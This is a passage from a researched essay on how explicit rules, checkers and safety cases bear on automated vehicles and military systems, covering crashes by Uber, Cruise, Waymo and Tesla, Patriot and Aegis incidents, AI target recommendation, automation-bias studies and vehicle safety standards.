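Another rule then delayed the response. False alarms had been making Uber's cars brake hard for no reason, so engineers had added a one-second pause in which the software checked the hazard and looked for a way round it. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow gradually. By then the car could not avoid the collision. It sounded the warning 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at 39 miles per hour.

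Uber's software paused for one second before braking, to prevent false alarms. Braking at the start of the pause would not have prevented the collision, because the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and needed about 26 to stop at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking the software allowed. It would, however, have slowed the car to under 20 miles per hour before impact. A proof of the braking rule would have had to count the pause as reaction time, which at the car's speed adds about 19 metres to the distance at which it must respond. Uber did not allow for that extra distance.

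This sequence began when the perception software kept changing its labels, and written rules then delayed the car's response. Because the rules were explicit, the NTSB could identify the discarded movement history, the missing provision for pedestrians and the pause, and determine when each had mattered. Uber could then change the rules. It made the software keep the movement history when a label changed, removed the pause and let the car brake to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision.

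Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, a simple safety system, while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with Herzberg moving in 20 slightly different ways. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are not independent evidence, because Volvo made the car.

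The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety practices as a contributing factor. The written rules explain why the software did not save Herzberg, but the software was still in development, and Uber was relying on the driver to make up for its failures.

### Cruise in San Francisco

The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service involved a fallback manoeuvre. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then set off again to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

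Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, traced the second movement to the software's response to collisions. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic. The woman's legs were in one camera's view, and the software briefly detected them but did not keep tracking her. The car stopped only when it detected abnormal wheel speeds, which it treated as a mechanical fault.

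Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is under the car. It makes sense when two cars have scraped each other, because a damaged car left in a busy lane can cause another crash. Cruise's designers had chosen it in advance as the response to a side impact, but the software did not establish that nobody was under the car. A fallback controller needs its own conditions for use, especially after a collision, when the sensors may be damaged or blocked and the software's description of the scene may be wrong.

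Investigators could explain why the car had moved once they knew the classification and the response to it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar event with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At one event per 100 million miles, even a fleet that had driven as far as Waymo's would have had only about three such events.

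The authorities could make little use of readable logic until they knew what had happened. Cruise's first written reports left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. An auditable system needs logs that investigators can obtain without relying on the company's account.

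### Recalls and investigations since 2025

Several recent failures involve rules that any learner driver could recite. A driver must not pass a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In temporal logic, this is roughly

**G** ( signals_active(*bus*) → ¬pass(*car*, *bus*) ).

Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly in Atlanta and Austin. In December 2025 the company recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. It said it had finished installing a correction on 17 November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has since opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the correction. Waymo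 reported no collisions in its recall filing.

In one of these incidents, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports, from the NTSB's preliminary findings, that the assistant incorrectly answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

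A checker that accepted the assistant's answer would have let the car pass, because the formula forbids passing only when the signals are active. A better rule would treat the signals as active until there was strong evidence that they were off, such as agreement between the cameras and the assistant. The car might then wait behind a bus with broken lights, but that is a minor problem compared with hitting a child. Waymo has not said publicly whether, in the other incidents, the cameras missed the signals, the planner mishandled them or the validation layer failed to reject the path.

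On 23 January 2026, a Waymo that had been travelling at 17 miles per hour hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from between other vehicles and had minor injuries. *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* quotes the company's claim that the car braked to below 6 miles per hour before the impact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school zone at drop-off time.

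Both could be right, because Waymo's claim is about how quickly the car reacted and NHTSA's question is partly about how fast it was going beforehand. RSS limits that earlier speed by requiring cars to allow for people they cannot see. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 5 metres only if it is travelling at about 13 miles per hour or less. At 17 miles per hour, it needs more than 7 metres. If Waymo's software contains such a limit for school zones, publishing it would let NHTSA decide whether the limit was too high or the car failed to apply it.

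NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving driver-assistance system for similar breaches of basic rules since October 2025. The inquiry covers about 2.9 million vehicles and followed 58 reports of traffic violations with the system in use, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Cars had driven through red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had since taken action there. The reports do not show whether the network misread the lights or detected them correctly and the car drove on anyway. A driver was supposed to be supervising, so each crash also involved a failure to intervene in time.

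An older Tesla recall shows how much easier it is to correct a written rule than a learned behavior. In early 2022 the company recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles because their software let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Engineers had deliberately programmed the cars to do this under listed conditions, such as when no pedestrians were nearby. The rule was readable and the cars followed it, but the behavior was illegal. Tesla disabled the function with a software update. A network that had learned rolling stops from human drivers would need retraining or a checker, and then testing to see whether it still rolled through stops.

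Recall notices vary in how much they reveal about the cause.

| Failure | What is public about the faulty component |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars hit gates and chains (recall, May 2025) | The notice describes the collisions but does not say which component failed |
| Zoox robotaxi crash in Las Vegas (recall, May 2025) | The software wrongly predicted another car's movement |
| Waymo cars passed school buses | Known for one incident, in which a remote assistant gave a wrong answer |
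| Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica | No finding yet |
| Tesla cars ran red lights and entered oncoming lanes | No finding yet |

Even the Zoox notice leaves out whether a separate safety system approved the path. An outsider cannot tell how a checker contributed to the failure in any of these cases or, for Tesla, whether the car had one.

### How much of the safety comes from the checker

Waymo's crash rate is the result of everything in its service, including the planner, the validation layer, the sensors, the maps, the remote assistants and the choice of streets. Suppose the planner alone would cause crashes at a rate *p* and the validation layer prevents a share *q* of them. The fleet data reveal only the product

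*p*(1 − *q*).

Waymo had about 180 injury crashes. If the safety layer prevented none, the planner alone would also have had about 180. If it prevented 90%, the planner alone would have had about 1,800, more than human drivers. The published crash rate would be the same in both cases, even though the layer would be almost unnecessary in the first and the planner would be unfit for the road without it in the second. The calculation also overstates the layer's possible effect, because it treats all the crashes as preventable, including those in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo.

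Comparing companies' crash rates does not isolate the effect of the validation layer. Waymo's vehicles use more kinds of sensors and more detailed maps than Tesla's and have no driver to take over, so a difference in crash rates could have many other explanations. Comparing software versions has a similar problem, because a new release may change both the planner and the layer.

The clearest test would be to switch the layer off in half the fleet, but that would put the public at risk. It would also require a lot of driving unless the layer had a large effect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need to drive about 35 million miles if the layer halved injury crashes, or about 420 million if it prevented a fifth of them, which is more than Waymo has driven in total.

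Companies could learn much of this without switching anything off, by recording every path that the checker rejects and simulating what would have happened if the car had followed it, much as Althoff's group did with a human driver's recorded journeys. The estimate would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers and pedestrians reacted. Even a count of rejections per million miles, with the share that independent reviewers judged necessary, would be more informative about the checker than a crash rate. Waymo, NVIDIA, Tesla and Wayve do not appear to have published such a count.

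## The record of rule-based weapons and military decision support

For decades, armed forces have used explicit rules to identify targets and control weapons. When those weapons failed, official inquiries sometimes published more detail about the software than most recall notices for automated vehicles contain.

Much of this record concerns two American air-defence systems. Aegis is a combat system for warships, and Patriot is a mobile battery of ground-based missiles. In both, software combines the radar's detections of each object into a track, which records the object's position, speed and direction. Operators decide beforehand what makes a track count as a threat and how the system may respond.

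Patriot's operators choose which types of object it intercepts, such as aircraft, cruise missiles or ballistic missiles. Aegis crews can enter if-then rules. The conditions can include a track's speed, altitude, distance and identification, and the actions range from alerting an operator to firing. Both systems can require a person's approval before firing or, in their automatic modes, fire unless a person stops them.

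A simplified rule for recognising an incoming missile might be

missile(*x*) ↔ fast(*x*) ∧ descending(*x*) ∧ approaching(*x*) ∧ ¬reply(*x*).

The last condition refers to identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Anyone can read this rule, and engineers could prove that the software follows it. But a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply either, and the formula does not distinguish it from a missile.

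### An arithmetic error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the air base there did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the software calculated time.

After detecting a possible Scud, Patriot predicts where it should appear next and processes only the radar signals from that area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud. The prediction needs the time in seconds, but the clock counts whole tenths of a second. A computer cannot store one tenth exactly in binary, much as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal, and Patriot's computer kept only 24 bits. It therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth.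 After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculated that this moved the range gate by 687 metres, which implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, about 1,680 metres per second, the shift would be 575 metres. Both figures are far above the 137-metre shift at which Patriot would lose its target. The shift would reach 137 metres after about 20 hours.

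A wrong clock need not affect the prediction if the whole program uses the same wrong time, because the prediction depends on the interval between two readings. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to only some parts of the software, so the errors no longer cancelled out.

The error was in the computer's arithmetic, not in the rule for recognising a Scud. Strauss and Mitsch's proof for their car controllers treated the computer's numbers as exact, and a proof of that kind would have missed the error. A proof about the 24-bit arithmetic could have shown how long the battery could run safely, and the software could then have warned the crew to restart it.

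People also had several chances to prevent the failure. Israeli crews recorded data from their own Patriots and found that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Army received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack but assumed that other crews did not run their systems for as long as eight hours.

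On 21 February the Army warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. It had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), so faster delivery within the country might have got it to Dhahran before the attack.

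### Accurate data misread on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's recordings with the crew's testimony. Aegis had accurately tracked the aircraft as it climbed, but shortly before the captain fired, a crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship.

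The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues who had been reliable before. A medical team suggested that stress had contributed to what they called "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misperceive information as fitting that expectation.

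The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute for the decision itself. He relied on large screens that could not show altitude as it changed.

The crew also appear to have received a misleading identification signal. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used. He had aimed the identification friend or foe (IFF) system at the airport the airliner had just left, and the system did not follow the airliner automatically. Military aircraft also used the airport, so the signal may have come from one on the ground.

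Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision. He argued that even if nobody had called the aircraft an F-14, it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

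If Crowe was right, that default contributed at least as much to the deaths as the misreading. Under it, the crew had to find evidence within minutes that an unknown aircraft was harmless. But both officers were judging their own armed forces, and the investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage.

Aegis was not designed to identify aircraft types, which Crowe called "a matter for human judgment". He recommended looking at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

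### Friendly aircraft in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The classification rule was too broad because it covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the battery faced only those that Iraq might have. A Tornado descending to land matched the rule. The rules of engagement then let the crew fire in self-defence without a further safeguard against hitting a friendly aircraft.

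The inputs were also wrong or missing. The Tornado did not respond to the IFF signal, most likely because of a power failure that its crew had no warning of. The battery lacked the codes for one IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though the codes might not have helped if the power failure had disabled every mode. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery crew had only limited information about other aircraft in the area.

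The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had put little emphasis on recognising false alarms. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A rule requiring the classification to last several more seconds before firing might have saved the Tornado's two crew members, but it would also have let a real missile get closer. Uber's engineers faced a similar choice when they added a pause before braking.

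On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reports. This time the software had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the task force counted eight successful interceptions and one probable one. The rules therefore helped to protect people in those areas, but the system also killed three friendly airmen.

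The number of friendly flights helps to explain this. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The same error rate would hardly matter in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly flights, which is closer to what the designers planned for.

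The task force recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they had the skills to use it. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

The three inquiries found different combinations of faults.

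| Case | Arithmetic | Rule | Input | Human use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Clock error grew with running time | No fault found | No fault found | Crews did not know when to restart |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | No fault found | Unknown aircraft assumed hostile | Identification signal probably from another aircraft | Crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending |
| Tornado, 2003 | No fault found | Missile criteria too broad | No IFF reply, and codes missing | Crew trained to trust the system |

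Proving that the software followed its specification could have prevented only the arithmetic error. It would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because their aircraft met the written definition of a missile.

### A safety envelope that worked

Explicit rules have a much better record in the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position, speed and direction, then compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also override the system.

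The trigger depends on how much height the recovery would use. At a constant speed *V*, pulling up at *n* times the force of gravity *g* from a dive at an angle *γ* below the horizontal uses a height of

(*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)].

At 250 metres per second and with *n* at 5, the aircraft loses about 210 metres of altitude pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 750 metres pulling out of a 60-degree dive. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses about 335 and 970 metres. A recovery triggered at a fixed minimum altitude would therefore start too late in a steep dive or too early in a shallow one. As with a car approaching a wall, the edge of the safety envelope depends on whether the fallback can still work.

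Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists three requirements for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, meaning the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in a dangerous situation. The second is not to interfere with low flying, close formations or combat manoeuvres. The third is to prevent collisions.

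This order makes sense even for a system meant to prevent crashes, because pilots would probably switch it off if it kept interrupting them. But it means the designers accept some crashes that a more intrusive system would prevent. The Air Force tested the balance on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. With 95% confidence, that puts the failure rate below about 0.2% in the conditions tested.

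The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the laboratory's latest count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, but the company helped develop the system and its figure is not official. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026.

Individual saves are unusually good evidence. Two pilots passed out in separate incidents over Nevada in 2020, and AGCAS took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet, according to Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives*. Both would almost certainly have died without it.

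The total doesn't show how much the system has reduced the crash rate, because it leaves out flying hours, unnecessary recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force once halted the Auto GCAS programme on the basis of accident data that also left out flying hours. Pete Mapes, a pilot physician, discovered the omission in 2003. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical failure.

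Auto GCAS has an easier task than Patriot because the ground does not move and the system does not have to judge anybody's intentions. Its map needs changing only when somebody builds something like a new mast. An unnecessary recovery usually wastes a few seconds, whereas an unnecessary missile launch can kill a friendly crew, so the same error rate could be acceptable in the F-16 and unacceptable in a Patriot battery.

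### Software that recommends targets

Newer military software uses neural networks trained on data to suggest targets. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The software company Palantir built most of its successor, the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other data and shows possible targets on a map. A person decides whether to pass each one on for attack.

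Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's rate fell below 30%. One officer told her he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with the system, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The software may save enough search time to make up for the difference, but the figures do not measure how thorough the officer's checks were.

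Israel's military has used two systems that have attracted more criticism, the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

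According to these officers, a check of several hundred cases found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate applied to everyone marked, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly identified. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The rule that a target must be male is explicit and anyone can check it, but it does not protect a man whom the software has mistaken for a militant.

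The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not released the records. In both accounts, software supplied information and people made the formal decision. The accounts differ on whether the software identified people as militants and how carefully anyone checked the results.

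The military has also said that it aims for a complete match between the Gospel's recommendations and the targets its analysts identify. Such a match could mean that the software is very accurate or that the analysts approve whatever it recommends. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what the analysts did when the software was wrong.

Reviewing 1,000 proposals takes less than six hours at 20 seconds each, but careful checking at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

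In June 2026 the Pentagon announced more AI-enabled tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. According to Bloomberg News, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described a network of AI agents that would give commanders information faster and keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. The Pentagon also said that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Pentagon has not said how much time people will have to make these decisions or how often they reject the AI's recommendations.

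### The school in Minab

Earlier in 2026, a strike hit an elementary school next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab, Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation but does not appear to have published a finding on the cause. Bloomberg News reports that the US military used the AI company Anthropic's tools in its Iran operations. This does not show that the tools had any part in choosing the school, so it is not grounds for attributing the strike to AI.

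The cause matters because different errors need different remedies. An old record might have listed the school as part of the base, in which case a more accurate network would not have helped. Or a person or program might have misread a recent image, somebody might have entered the wrong coordinates, or a weapon might have missed.

Some targeting experts hope that an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. This would be a simple written rule that uses information separate from the military's own records, so it could catch a school those records had missed. It would depend on the public map being right and on the reviewer taking the warning seriously.

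### Whether people check what the software tells them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends, or to miss what it does not report, despite other evidence. The officer on the *Vincennes* made a different mistake by trusting his colleagues over an accurate machine. The crew that shot down the Tornado is a better example of automation bias, though the Army had trained them to trust the system.

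In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues published an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, its users took that action about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted the recommendation.

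In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to Lavender's in two experiments with 558 people. Participants saw brief images of enemies and civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire a missile at one of them. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

How much people know about AI may affect how far they rely on it. For a 2024 paper, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, and those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much. The tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. This does not prove that training would help, because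 people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways.

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and no lives were at stake. Trained crews might do better, but they might do worse when tired and expecting an attack.

Explanations do not necessarily help people check an AI system's recommendations. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The tasks, such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions, were unlike combat, but a plausible reason for a bad target could also reassure an officer.

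In five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the system when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the system's answer much easier to check.

A readable rule can meet that condition. In the earlier example of the clinic missing from the protected list, a screen that showed the list's date would let an officer see at once that the list was nine days old. If the screen instead showed a score of 87 out of 100, based on phone contacts and movements, the officer could not verify it in 20 seconds. But a readable rule can give false confidence if the screen reports only that the target passed.

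Armed forces could test this by inserting known errors among the proposals and counting how many the officers catch with a rule, with an explanation and with neither. Airport security services already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans.

The procedure for using AI advice may do more to prevent over-reliance than an explanation of the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of presenting AI advice on 199 people. Requiring people to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An officer approving 80 targets an hour would also have reason to dislike these designs, because each would take up some of the 45 seconds available per target.

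## What regulators and armed forces accept as evidence of safety

Before a car or a weapon goes into service, somebody has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. The developer may have a proof about a braking rule, results from a test track and a record of earlier use, but these support different claims. Many safety engineers and some regulators therefore ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

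### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle around a hospital campus at up to 6 metres per second (about 22 kilometres per hour). It claims the shuttle will stop for anyone standing in its path at least 10 metres ahead. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 7.5 metres to stop from top speed. The company's argument for this claim has four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

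| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After detecting a person, the shuttle stops within 7.5 metres | Proof of the braking rule | The proof assumes a certain braking strength |
| The brakes are that strong on campus roads | 200 test stops, wet and dry | Brakes wear out |
| The shuttle detects anyone in its path by 10 metres | 3,000 trials without a miss | The trials may not resemble the campus |
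| All this stays true in service | Operating record of detections, stops and near misses | Somebody may get hurt before the record reveals a problem |

The proof is the most certain evidence in the table, but it supports only the first step. The evidence for detection is the weakest. With no misses in 3,000 trials, the company can be 95% confident that the shuttle misses at most about one person in 1,000. If 50 people a day stand in its path, that rate still allows a miss every 20 days. A reviewer should therefore ask for more evidence about detection before asking for a more thorough proof.

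*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), sets out a general pattern for such arguments. It is advice rather than regulation. The pattern starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then divides that claim in two, for operation inside and outside the conditions the system was designed for. The shuttle's developers would have to show that it can recognise fog too thick for its cameras and stop safely when this happens.

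For operation inside those conditions, developers list the hazardous scenarios and specify what the system must do in each. They then divide these requirements among smaller and smaller parts of the design. At each level, they either show directly that the design meets a requirement or pass it down to the next level. A proof about a checker fits this process well because it shows that one part meets one requirement.

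The pattern also marks where developers must defend the argument's assumptions, such as the list of hazards. No proof about the shuttle's software can show that the list is complete. Developers must also look for shared causes of failure, such as a perception error that affects both the planner and its checker.

Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone else has already defined "sufficiently safe". They acknowledge that defining it is extremely difficult, partly because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent system without autonomy. Their guidance covers only work done before the system enters service. The July 2026 version mainly revises the verification stage.

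A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A safety case needs a reviewer who looks for faults in it and has the authority to reject it.

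### What vehicle standards ask for

Four documents shape much of the safety work on automated vehicles.

| Document | What it covers | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electronics and software | Rate each hazard, set safety requirements and show that the design meets them |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm without a fault, as when a working camera's picture is misread | Search for dangerous scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
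| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Components that use AI | Set requirements for the network and its training data, and argue that it meets them |
| UL 4600 (first published in 2020) | The whole automated product | Write a safety case, have it independently assessed and track whether its claims hold in service |

None of these vehicle safety standards requires a mathematical proof or a written rule that constrains the car while it drives. ISO 26262 comes closest. It recommends formal verification as one of several methods for software with the two highest of its four risk ratings, but developers can use other methods if they justify the choice.

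ISO 26262 also gives developers a reason to build a checker, because it lets them divide a safety requirement between two independent components and hold only one to the highest rating. The learned planner could then be an ordinary component, provided the checker meets the highest rating and no fault in the planner can disable it. This is close to Sha's original idea. But developers have to show that the two components are independent, which they cannot do if the checker relies on the planner's perception network to find pedestrians.

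ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every component is working as designed, such as a vehicle failing to detect a pedestrian. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown to developers, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and drive or simulate to discover new ones. It is hard to show that few undiscovered hazardous scenarios remain. If the last 100,000 miles of testing revealed none, vehicles could still encounter one as often as about every 33,000 miles, at 95% confidence. A fleet covering a million miles a week could then encounter up to about 30 each week.

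UL 4600 lets developers choose their design and tests, and it sets no maximum crash rate. It is useful mainly for the questions it requires them to answer. Both UL 4600 and IEEE 2846, the standard on assumptions about other road users, make weak reasoning easier to see, but neither specifies how safe a car must be.

### Who approves a driverless car

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but they include no general test of driving software, and no federal official has to approve a safety case before a car goes on the road. Once it is on the road, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. States can demand more. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars and can suspend those permits, as it did with Cruise.

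Many other countries, including those of the European Union and Japan, use type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before sale and can refuse it. Some of the technical rules come from the United Nations. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and contains a rule that a checker could enforce. If another car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision when the time to collision exceeds

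*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before braking and then assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The other car must also have been visibly moving across for a minimum time. If it cuts in closer than the limit, the regulation does not require the automated car to avoid the crash.

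This is a written requirement about behaviour, and authorities check it with tests. A manufacturer may meet it with a hand-written rule or a trained network.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum for a vote scheduled for June. New UN regulations take effect about six months after the UN notifies the countries concerned, so this one could not apply before 2027. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to submit a safety case, undergo an audit of its safety management, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and report on safety in service, but it would not have to supply a mathematical proof.

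Companies also set their own criteria. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve that the company applies before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. They are meant to show that the car meets its stated requirements and performs well where it will drive. They also cover whether Waymo has reduced the known risks and can detect new ones. The goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk". After each deployment, Waymo compares its predictions with crash data.

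A steering committee and a safety board inside Waymo oversee its release decisions. Waymo has published its criteria, so outsiders can question whether they are the right ones, but to judge whether a particular release met them, outsiders would need the evidence that the committee and board saw. Waymo writes that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready, so another company could use different criteria and also call its cars safe.

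### Aviation and machine learning

Aviation authorities approve aircraft before they fly, and they accept formal proofs as evidence about software. Under the usual guidance, DO-178C, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some tests with formal proofs. Tracing requirements this way works poorly for neural networks, because nobody can link a particular requirement to a particular weight.

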